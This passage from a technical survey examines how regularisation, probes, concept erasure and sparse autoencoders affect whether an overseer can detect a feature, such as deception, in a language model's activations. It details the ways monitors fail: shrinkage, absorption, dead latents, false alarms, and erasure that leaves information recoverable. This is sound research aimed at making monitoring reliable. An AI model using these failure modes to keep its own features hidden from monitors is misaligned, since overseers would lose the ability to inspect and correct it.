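Without the ReLU, and with constants left out, the loss comes to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum is the error from the single-feature example, with |Wᵢ|² in place of w². The second is interference, the error that arises when the directions of two features overlap.

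Adding weight decay, λΣ|Wᵢ|², shows how the two costs combine. Suppose the network starts to store a new feature i, very faintly, along a direction u of length one. This lowers the loss only if

2Iᵢ > λ + Σⱼ (Iᵢ + Iⱼ)(Wⱼ·u)².

The sum is zero in an unused direction, so the condition is still Iᵢ > λ/2. If another feature j already occupies that direction with a vector of length one, the condition becomes Iᵢ > Iⱼ + λ, so feature i must be the more important of the two. Interference acts like additional weight decay and can keep a feature out even when λ is zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

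A ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so two sparse features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Errors arise only when both features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and dropped the least important. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. There were sharp transitions between dropping a feature, having it share dimensions with others, and giving it its own dimension.

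*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reproduced this behaviour with 32 features, 8 dimensions and 95% sparsity, making each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before. The trained network represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important, whose columns shrank almost to zero. Each of these 10 was less than a tenth as important as the first feature. Bal's loss contains no weight penalty, and at λ = 0 the single-feature formula predicts that all 32 would be kept, so the network dropped these features because it lacked room for them in its 8 dimensions.

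A network can drop some features even when all of them are equally important. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) gave 10,000 features the same importance and frequency, with about 50 active at a time and again no weight penalty in the loss. Networks below a critical width still split the features into two groups, one with vectors of ordinary length and one with vectors close to zero. The features were interchangeable, so the data could not have determined which ones the network dropped.

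Above the critical width, the networks stored every feature. That width grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the number active at once. When the features differed in frequency, narrower networks tended to keep the common ones, and storing the rarer ones required more width.

### Using weight decay to control superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control how many features a toy network represents. Most of their networks had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. The i-th most common feature occurred with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made the rare features rarer. They varied the weight decay from 1 down to −1. Negative weight decay, which is unusual, pulls the length of every feature's vector towards 1 and so keeps rare features from vanishing.

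With large positive decay, the number of features that the network stored fell to about the number of dimensions, and the common features were the likeliest to survive. With small or negative decay, the network stored nearly all of them in overlapping directions. Under positive decay, the vector lengths clustered near 0 and near 1, so most features either stayed almost intact or vanished. (The optimiser was AdamW, whose decay differs from an L2 penalty, so the formula above does not predict the exact cut-off.)

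A weight decay of about 0.5 came closest to giving each of the most common features its own dimension. Stronger decay removed features that the network had room to represent perfectly.

Liu and colleagues studied why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow, and found two regimes. When superposition is weak, the loss comes from the features the model drops and is roughly proportional to their combined frequency. Each extra dimension lets the model represent the next most common feature. The loss then follows a power law in the width d only if the feature frequencies also follow one. If the exponent of the frequencies, α, is above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/d^(α−1).

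When superposition is strong, the network stores all or nearly all the features, and the loss comes from the overlaps between their directions. The average squared overlap between directions spread evenly over d dimensions is about 1/d, so the loss falls as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequency distributions. It falls faster when the frequencies are very uneven.

Liu and colleagues tested which regime describes real models using the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the final matrix, which turns the last representation into a score for every token. Every token had a vector of non-zero length, although the vocabularies are far larger than the widths. As the width d grew, the squared overlaps between vectors fell roughly as 1/d, and the part of the loss that depends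 on width fell as 1/d^(0.91 ± 0.04). They concluded that these models are in the strong regime.

This suggests that language models pack features together far more than they drop them, but the evidence covers only tokens. The training loss depends on the model's scores for every token, so training directly favours giving each one a vector. A property such as "this passage reports a test that nobody ran" has no row in the final matrix, so these measurements can't show whether a model has kept it. Liu and colleagues did not study why language models end up in the strong regime. They also acknowledge that encouraging superposition could make models harder to interpret.

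### Rare tokens in language models

Pinto and colleagues tested more directly how weight decay affects information that a language model rarely needs. They trained OpenELM and Qwen2 models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay, and measured the loss separately for common and rare tokens.

As weight decay rose from 0 to 1, the ordinary training loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068. The balanced loss, which counts every vocabulary item equally and so gives rare tokens much more influence, rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Common tokens were largely unaffected. A developer who watched only the ordinary loss would have missed the larger rise. At a decay of 0.1, however, even the balanced loss rose only to 0.070.

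The direction of the effect fits the formula, because a rare token has a small m. But accuracy on the balanced measure fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%. The models still ranked the right token first but gave it a lower probability, which suggests weakening more than removal. Pinto and colleagues measured predictions on the training text, not representations, so their results do not show where in the network the weakening occurred.

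Rare tokens are at a disadvantage even without weight decay, because Adam divides each update by the recent gradient size. When a rare token appears, its gradient is large, so Adam divides the upward correction by a large number. Until the token next appears, Adam divides the small downward corrections by smaller and smaller numbers.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, calculated the probability that a model learns to predict for a token that appears at regular intervals, when trained with RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam. That probability depends mainly on κ, the gap between appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory. At κ = 1, it settles at 77% of the token's true frequency, and at κ = 10 it settles at about 3%. With common settings and a batch of 4,096, κ exceeds 1 for every token rarer than about 12 in a million. Plain gradient descent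 does not have this bias. With an adaptive optimiser, turning off weight decay would therefore not be enough to bring the predicted probabilities of rare tokens up to their true frequencies.

### Dropped or packed in with others?

An overseer who fails to find a feature needs to know whether the network dropped it or stored it in dimensions shared with other features. Bal shows that a common measure, feature dimensionality, can mislead on this question even in a toy network, where the matrix W can be inspected directly. Feature dimensionality is the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself. It is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, and 1/2 for each of two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

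Bal trained a network with 160 features, 20 dimensions and 99% sparsity. The measure was about 0.08 for every feature, low enough to suggest that all 160 were missing. Yet the average squared length of their vectors was 1.40, and the network reconstructed its input well. It still represented every feature, but each one overlapped slightly with many others. The measure can also fail in the opposite direction, because a feature whose vector has almost no length can score 1, so researchers need to check the vector's length as well.

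Stopping training too early can also make features appear to share dimensions. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, there is no reason for superposition, but in Bal's first runs at 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Sparse features appear in few training batches, so the network was still learning them when the first runs ended.

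In a real model nobody knows W, and an overseer has only the activations. Projecting the activations onto a packed feature's direction gives the feature's strength plus noise from the other active features. Guo and colleagues approximate this noise with a bell curve. If 50 other features are active at strength 1 and the directions are evenly spread, the noise has a standard deviation of about √(50/d).

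With 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.22. An alarm set at 0.5, halfway between the values for absent and present, goes off by mistake on about 1.3% of inputs. If the feature occurs in one input out of 1,000, false alarms outnumber real ones by about thirteen to one. With 4,000 dimensions, the standard deviation falls to 0.11 and false alarms to about four per million inputs. If the network has dropped the feature, the reading is only noise at any width, so no threshold helps.

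## What can a probe show about whether a feature is present?

The false-alarm calculation above assumed that the overseer knows the feature's direction. In practice, a probe has to learn the direction from labelled examples. It may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, or fail to detect a feature that is still there.

### Training and testing

The researcher splits the labelled activations into three sets: one to fit the probe, one to choose its settings and one to test it. Most probes are logistic regressions, fitted by minimising the cross-entropy loss, usually with an L2 penalty on the probe's weights **w**. The researcher then compares the probe's accuracy on the test set with that of always guessing the most common label. Many studies instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the property than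 to a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

*FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand industrial machines, uses a careful version of this procedure. A model that gives a wrong answer about a fault may have no representation of the fault, or may have one that it cannot report. To distinguish these cases, the researchers fitted logistic probes to the activations of Qwen3-4B, with a small neural network as a nonlinear comparison. They repeated the preprocessing within each training split so that no test example influenced its own score. They also asked the model the same questions directly.

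If a probe does well on new examples, the property can be decoded from that layer, though the model may not use it. If the probe fails, that shows only that this kind of probe, with this much data, could not decode the property. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe was used to look for information in a language model's activations about the option the model did not choose. It performed near chance on 293 test pairs. Although the protocol was fixed in advance and the sample was large enough by the paper's own criteria, the result could mean either that the information was not accessible in those activations or that the probe could not decode it.

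### Information that a linear probe cannot use

Suppose a representation consists of two bits, A and B, with all four combinations equally common. Linear probes for A and for B are always right. A third linear probe is trained for XOR, which is true when A differs from B. When XOR is true, the representation is (0, 1) or (1, 0), which average to (½, ½). When it is false, the representation is (0, 0) or (1, 1), which also average to (½, ½).

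*LEACE* (2023) proved that when the class averages coincide, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. Training therefore sets the weights to zero, and the probe is right 50% of the time. A line drawn by hand can get three of the four points right, the best case given earlier for the re-encoded language feature. Cross-entropy training does not produce that line because the fourth point is on the wrong side and three times as far from it as the others. A probe with a small hidden layer gets all four right.

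Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the reader into a definition. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average of −log₂ p(y|x) that any probe in V can reach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for probes that ignore X. The usable information is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

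If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. In the two-bit example, X carries 1 bit of information about whether A differs from B, but linear probes can use none of it.

Computation cannot add mutual information, but it can add usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no information for a reader with unlimited computing power but makes the message readable to others. A linear probe may therefore fail to detect a feature at one layer and detect it at the next. Xu and colleagues also examined representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of classifiers. On three standard datasets, other families often recovered more of the attribute than the family used in training.

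### How much did the probe learn by itself?

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this using part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and uses the same tag wherever the word appears. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

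A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, and its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the representation because it also did well on the control task. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Weight decay on the probe also raised selectivity at the right strength, but dropout did not do so reliably.

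Selectivity can change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 points against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. This points to a weakness of the method that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) discusses, which is that a representation may contain information that helps with the control task even though the labels are random. The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states along a chain of reasoning. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut, and one of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average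 AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the representations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. In the online version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, both sides train a probe on them, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next batch. This repeats with growing batches. The total is

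L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next batch of labels | their representations),

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K the number of possible labels and pᵢ the probe trained on everything sent so far. If a few examples suffice to learn the property, the total is small. A second version counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and the two gave similar results.

On ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for parts of speech and 91.9% for the control task, which uses random labels. The description lengths from the second version were 85 kilobits for parts of speech and 470 kilobits for the control task. On the embeddings themselves, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description was still longer.

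Voita and Titov also probed a version of ELMo with random weights above the embeddings. It reached 95.7% on parts of speech, compared with 97.8% for the trained model, so a high score does not show that training put the feature there. The description length was 273 kilobits for the random version and 209 for the trained model. Description length is useful for studying regularisation because a weakened feature should take more examples to learn, and so more bits, even if a probe with plenty of data eventually reaches the same accuracy as before.

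### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

Neither of these methods shows whether the model relies on the information the probe detects. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this by deleting a property from the representation and measuring how the model's predictions change. The deletion method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for the property and projects the representations so that this classifier can no longer distinguish anything. It then repeats both steps until a new classifier does hardly better than guessing the most common label. Because any deletion may harm the model's predictions, Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

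Researchers removed information about coarse parts of speech from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, by deleting 264 directions. This cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting 264 random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe read the markers for the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but deleting them left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is a small number.

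Those figures are for words that BERT could see. When the words were masked, as in training, deleting the phrase-start markers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions, so BERT may use them a little. For grammatical dependencies, INLP deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting the same number at random lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the loss came from deleting so many dimensions rather than from deleting dependencies in particular.

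Amnesic probing roughly estimates the importance I in the weight-decay formula, since it measures how much task performance drops when the feature is removed. The phrase markers had very little importance at that layer but were still easy to read. So a feature that contributes almost nothing to the task can survive ordinary training.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

The result about class averages also leads to a cleaner way of deleting a property. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions in which the class averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. It changes the representations less than any other linear edit that makes the class averages equal. On BERT, LEACE removed part-of-speech information by deleting 17 dimensions. INLP had deleted 360 after 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could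 still find some of that information.

The choice of erasure method affected the conclusions. Erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 6 of BERT with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE. When the researchers applied LEACE at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A cruder method raised it to 3.24, worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone. Random erasure had no visible effect.

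Linear erasure prevents only linear probes from recovering a feature. In the two-bit example, the class averages for "A differs from B" are already equal, so LEACE would leave the representation unchanged. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes of face photographs, such as high cheekbones, from the representations of four vision models. A linear probe then scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the mathematics guarantees, and 0.538 to 0.554 on new data. A small neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903.

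A property that seems absent from a representation may also be recoverable with additional information. If a representation stores only whether A differs from B, it reveals nothing about A by itself, but anyone who knows B can work out A. He et al. found a real case in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After LEACE had erased the tube from the representation, a probe for it had an AUROC of 0.804. Knowing the diagnosis alone gives 0.886, so the representation seemed to add nothing. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

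*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that LEACE, a method designed to delete a property from a model's activations, can leave information about that property in the way activations vary together, where a quadratic probe recovers it. Regularisation is not aimed at any particular feature, so if a linear probe fails after regularised training, that is weak evidence that the feature has been removed. The paper therefore distinguishes between monitoring with the original probe, with a refitted linear probe and with nonlinear probes.

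Even nonlinear probes differ in how accurately they recover the same property. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a nonlinear eraser on a dataset where guessing is 50.1% accurate. After erasure, a four-layer network recovered the property with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%.

### The probe's own regularisation

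The penalty on a probe's weights also affects which direction it finds. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared three ways of finding a direction for a numerical property. Ordinary least squares (OLS) minimises the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds an L2 penalty, λ|**w**|². Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for the direction along which changing the activations changes the model's output correctly, regardless of how well that direction predicts the property. It therefore serves as a reference for what the network uses.

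Along each principal direction of the activations, the fitted weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, c their covariance with the property and n the number of examples. In a direction unrelated to the property, chance alone makes c about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the property's standard deviation. Without a penalty the weight is then about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, noise produces a weight of about 0.011 where σ is 1, and about 11 where σ is 0.001. A penalty of λ = 10,000 cuts the larger weight to about 0.00001. An OLS probe can therefore depend mostly on directions in which the activations hardly vary.

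Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. In a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states, they probed for the correct probability of each state. In Llama-2-7B, they probed for a named person's year of birth. For Llama, they took one person's activation, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value for a person born in another decade, and checked whether the predicted decade changed accordingly. They chose λ by how well such interventions worked. Both error columns below are mean squared errors.

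| Model | Method | Error in reading the property | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

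The OLS probes predicted both properties most accurately, but intervening along their directions had almost no effect. On Llama, the error without any intervention is 13.7. The chosen ridge probes predicted the properties less accurately, but their directions and intervention effects were close to those of DAS. Stronger penalties made the interventions worse again.

Testing the OLS probe on new data exposed the problem on Llama but not on the small transformer. On Llama, the probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. On the small transformer, the OLS probe remained about ten times as accurate as ridge on new data, but it still had no effect on the output. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

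Ridge only halved the intervention error on Llama, the one language model in the study. The theory covers numerical properties, whereas most monitoring probes are logistic. It explains why OLS goes wrong but doesn't prove that ridge finds the direction the network uses. Choosing λ this way also requires knowing what the output should be after an intervention, which is much harder to specify for deception than for a year of birth.

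A probe can mislead with or without a penalty when used to compare a model before and after regularisation. If training or rounding removes directions with tiny variance, an OLS probe fails even though the direction the model uses is intact. A penalised probe may miss a weakened feature. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) points out that shrinking a direction deletes nothing, because a new linear probe can compensate with a larger weight, but a penalty discourages that weight. With λ/n = 0.01, the ridge formula recovers 99% of the size of a feature whose variance is 1. If the model shrinks the feature a hundredfold, the same probe recovers only 1%.

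### A checklist for claiming removal

A claim that regularisation removed a feature needs support on each of these points.

1. The same procedure finds the feature in a comparison model trained without the regulariser, on the same texts and at the same layer and token. Otherwise the labels or the probe may be at fault.
2. A probe fitted to the new model's activations fails, and not just the old probe.
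3. Several kinds of nonlinear probe fail as well, over a range of penalties.
4. Scores on new data stay at the baseline when the number of training examples grows tenfold. If they start to climb, the feature is weakened.
5. The probes also fail among examples that share the same task label, so that a related property is not hiding what remains.
6. The probes fail at other layers and tokens too, or the claim covers only the layer and token tested.
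7. The model can no longer do things that require the feature. If it still can, the feature survives somewhere in some form.
8. The claim names the probes, the amount of data and the highest score that any of them reached. *LEACE* notes that a representation could in principle hold a property in encrypted form, which no practical probe would detect.

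## Can a sparse autoencoder miss a feature that the model still has?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself regularised, so a feature can be absent from its dictionary while the model stays exactly as it was.

### The training loss and shrinkage

Write zᵢ for the strength that the encoder gives to latent i, which is never negative, and **x̂** for the decoder's reconstruction of the representation **x**. In the original design, training minimises

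|**x** − **x̂**|² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The second term is an L1 penalty. Each latent's direction needs a fixed length, usually one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead*.

Suppose that one latent's direction matches a feature exactly, that no other latent is active, and that the model stores the feature at strength a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz. Its slope, −2(a − z) + λ, is zero at z = a − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best permitted strength is zero, so

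z = max(0, a − λ/2).

With λ = 0.4, the SAE gives a reading of 0.8 for a feature that the model stores at strength 1, and a reading of 0 for one at strength 0.15. This underestimate is called shrinkage, and it can make a weakened feature look like a removed one. For example, if stronger weight decay on the model halves a feature from 0.3 to 0.15, the SAE's reading falls from 0.1 to 0.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested trained SAEs for shrinkage. They kept the directions and the choice of active latents fixed, and adjusted only the latents' strengths to give the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average, so the penalty had been holding them down. Bal repeated the test on a toy network and measured a rise of 22.5%.

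### Thresholds and fixed budgets

Two newer designs avoid shrinkage. One, the TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues, keeps the k largest strengths for each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. In Bal's test, the best strengths for a TopK SAE differed from its actual strengths by only 0.05%.

The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives each latent a threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, whatever their strength. In the one-latent example, using the latent adds λ to the loss and removes an error of a², so it lowers the loss only if a is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.04 the cut-off is 0.2, the same as before. A feature at strength 1 now gets a value of 1, but one at 0.15 still gets 0.

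TopK keeps only the k most active latents, so it has no fixed cut-off. With k = 2 and three features at strengths 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the third reads 0, though the same feature at strength 0.1 would register if nothing else were active. A monitor could therefore miss a feature because other features in the text had become more active. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, the GPT-4o study mentioned earlier, trained its SAE with TopK but used a shared threshold for monitoring, which makes each latent independent of the others.

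### Absorption

A sparse autoencoder can also miss a strong, common feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced one cause to hierarchies of features, in which one feature occurs only when another does. For example, the token "short" always starts with S.

They first built a toy case with four features in perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. Then they let the second feature occur only together with the first. The first feature's latent stopped activating whenever the second feature was present, and the second feature's latent pointed in a direction that combined both features.

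The sparsity penalty explains why an autoencoder can merge two features into one latent. When both features are active at strength 1, two separate latents have a total strength of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions gives the same perfect reconstruction with a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. A penalty that counts active latents also favours the merger, because it leaves one active latent instead of two.

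The same thing happens in language models. Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of various words, and compared linear probes for each letter with the latents of published SAEs. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 fired instead. Its direction had about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to the "starts with S" probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the feature.

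Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the "starts with S" component was first removed from the latent's direction. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" feature even though the latent labelled "starts with S" had an activation of zero.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and no SAE matched the linear probes at the first-letter task. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. Absorption has persisted through several generations of SAE design, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn feature hierarchies explicitly, still uses that task to measure it.

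First letters matter little to an overseer, but many properties that do matter form hierarchies. A latent for "this report is false" might fire on most false reports but not on reports of tests that nobody ran, because a separate latent fires on those. Looking at the texts on which the broad latent fires would not reveal the false reports it misses.

Besides hierarchy, an SAE can miss a feature because two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions along the same line. Researchers often ignore the sign when they match latents to features, so a latent on that line counts as a match for both, but it fires for only one because its strength can't be negative. In Bal's toy network, a well-trained SAE had a closely matching latent for all 22 stored features, but two of those latents never fired when their feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 failed in this way,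 mostly because TopK kept other, stronger latents instead. Bal then examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small and found a close match for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of those seven latents didn't fire when its concept was present. The other 76 concepts may be missing from the dictionary, or the hand-written concepts may have given poor directions to search for.

### Dead latents and rare features

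Some latents stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died. To prevent this, they started each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. With both changes, 7% of the latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on the activations of GPT-4.

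A dead latent is unused capacity and doesn't correspond to any particular lost feature. The definition also includes some working latents. If a feature occurs on average once in 20 million tokens, a latent that detects it perfectly has about a 61% chance of not activating for 10 million tokens and being counted as dead.

Rare features are the most likely to lack a latent. In the one-latent example, giving a feature of strength a its own latent lowers the L1 loss by (a − λ/2)² whenever the feature occurs. If it occurs in a fraction p of tokens, the average reduction is p(a − λ/2)². With λ = 0.4, a latent for a feature of strength 1 that occurs once in a million tokens lowers the average loss by 0.00000064. A latent for a feature of strength 0.5 that occurs once in a hundred tokens lowers it by 0.0009, about 1,400 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, the SAE with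 the lowest loss leaves out the rarer feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. The activations had 100 dimensions, and about 20 features were active at a time. The features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. The researchers trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 latents. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four still reconstructed about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as a fairly good result.

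Rarity was only part of the problem. When the researchers made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another design, BatchTopK, found only three of the 3,200.

Larger dictionaries help to some extent. Gao and colleagues looked for 61 known properties, such as sentiment and language, and found that SAEs with more latents generally had a single latent that matched each property better. But larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and larger dictionaries bring more absorption. Even an SAE with 16 million latents left out much of what GPT-4 uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

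Stronger sparsity pressure can leave far more latents dead. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) trained an image model together with an SAE of 8,192 latents, and cut the number of latents active per image from 500 to 50 over 50 passes through the data. The images were synthetic and varied in only five or six factors, such as shape, size and colour. By the end, 34% of the latents were dead on the simpler dataset and 63% on the more complex one. With an L1 penalty instead of a limit on active latents, the figures were 42% and 91%. Another hundred passes revived none of the dead latents on the simpler dataset and about 3% of all latents on the other.

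Meanwhile, there was no clear change in the images' reconstruction error or in a global quality score that measures how cleanly each factor is confined to one dimension. A developer who tracked only those two numbers would have had no warning. The score describes the image model's own ten-number code, not the SAE's dictionary, so this is roughly what we would expect if the model kept its features while the SAE lost its latents. However, the score was very noisy (in one condition its mean was 0.226 and its standard deviation 0.248), so a real decline could have gone unnoticed.

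The dead latents also don't prove that any factor lost its last latent, because six factors need far fewer than 8,192 latents. On the more complex dataset, the number of latents closely tied to a single factor fell from 905 to 328 under the fixed budget, and 86 remained under the L1 penalty. For the simpler dataset, Roy and colleagues give two different final counts, 1,188 and 328, so the size of that loss is unclear.

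### Different seeds and weight penalties

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn substantially different dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) measured this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close counterpart in the other SAE. Across three seeds, fewer than 2% of latents were shared.

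Adding an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights, on top of the usual limit on active latents, raised the shared fraction of live latents to about 35%. The penalty also killed about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 live latents out of 16,384 in the SAE examined most closely. 35% of those is about 600 latents, while 2% of the original dictionary is about 330.

Steering improved as well. Researchers steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations while it writes, then check whether the text moves towards the concept the latent is supposed to represent. This worked in 6.3% of attempts without the weight penalty and 13.0% with it, as scored by a language model. But those figures cover only latents that an automatic method could validly describe, which were all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE but only 185 of the 300 from the regularised SAE. If the other 115 count as failures, the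 success rate with the penalty falls to 8%.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, though they did not compare against an ordinary sparse autoencoder of that size. The surviving latents are more reproducible, which makes them better to study. But an overseer checking for anything worrying needs coverage of the model's features, and the penalty reduces that coverage.

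The form of the penalty matters. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) penalised the latents in TopK SAEs for vision models that just missed selection for a given image. They exempted any latent that no image in the batch had selected, because the penalty would otherwise make it more likely to die. The images that activated a latent became more alike in every setting they tried. For one model, the similarity score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 while reconstruction stayed as good, and the number of dead latents mostly stayed level or fell.

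Latents can differ between seeds without being arbitrary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B represents concepts such as temperature, age and the days of the week along curves, not single directions. An SAE can cover a curve with many latents, each active on one stretch. Two SAEs may divide the same curve at different places and both reconstruct it well. A search for one "temperature" latent would then fail, although the dictionary contains the information. On artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the curves by grouping latents based on which fired together and which excluded each other.

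### Comparisons with simpler tools

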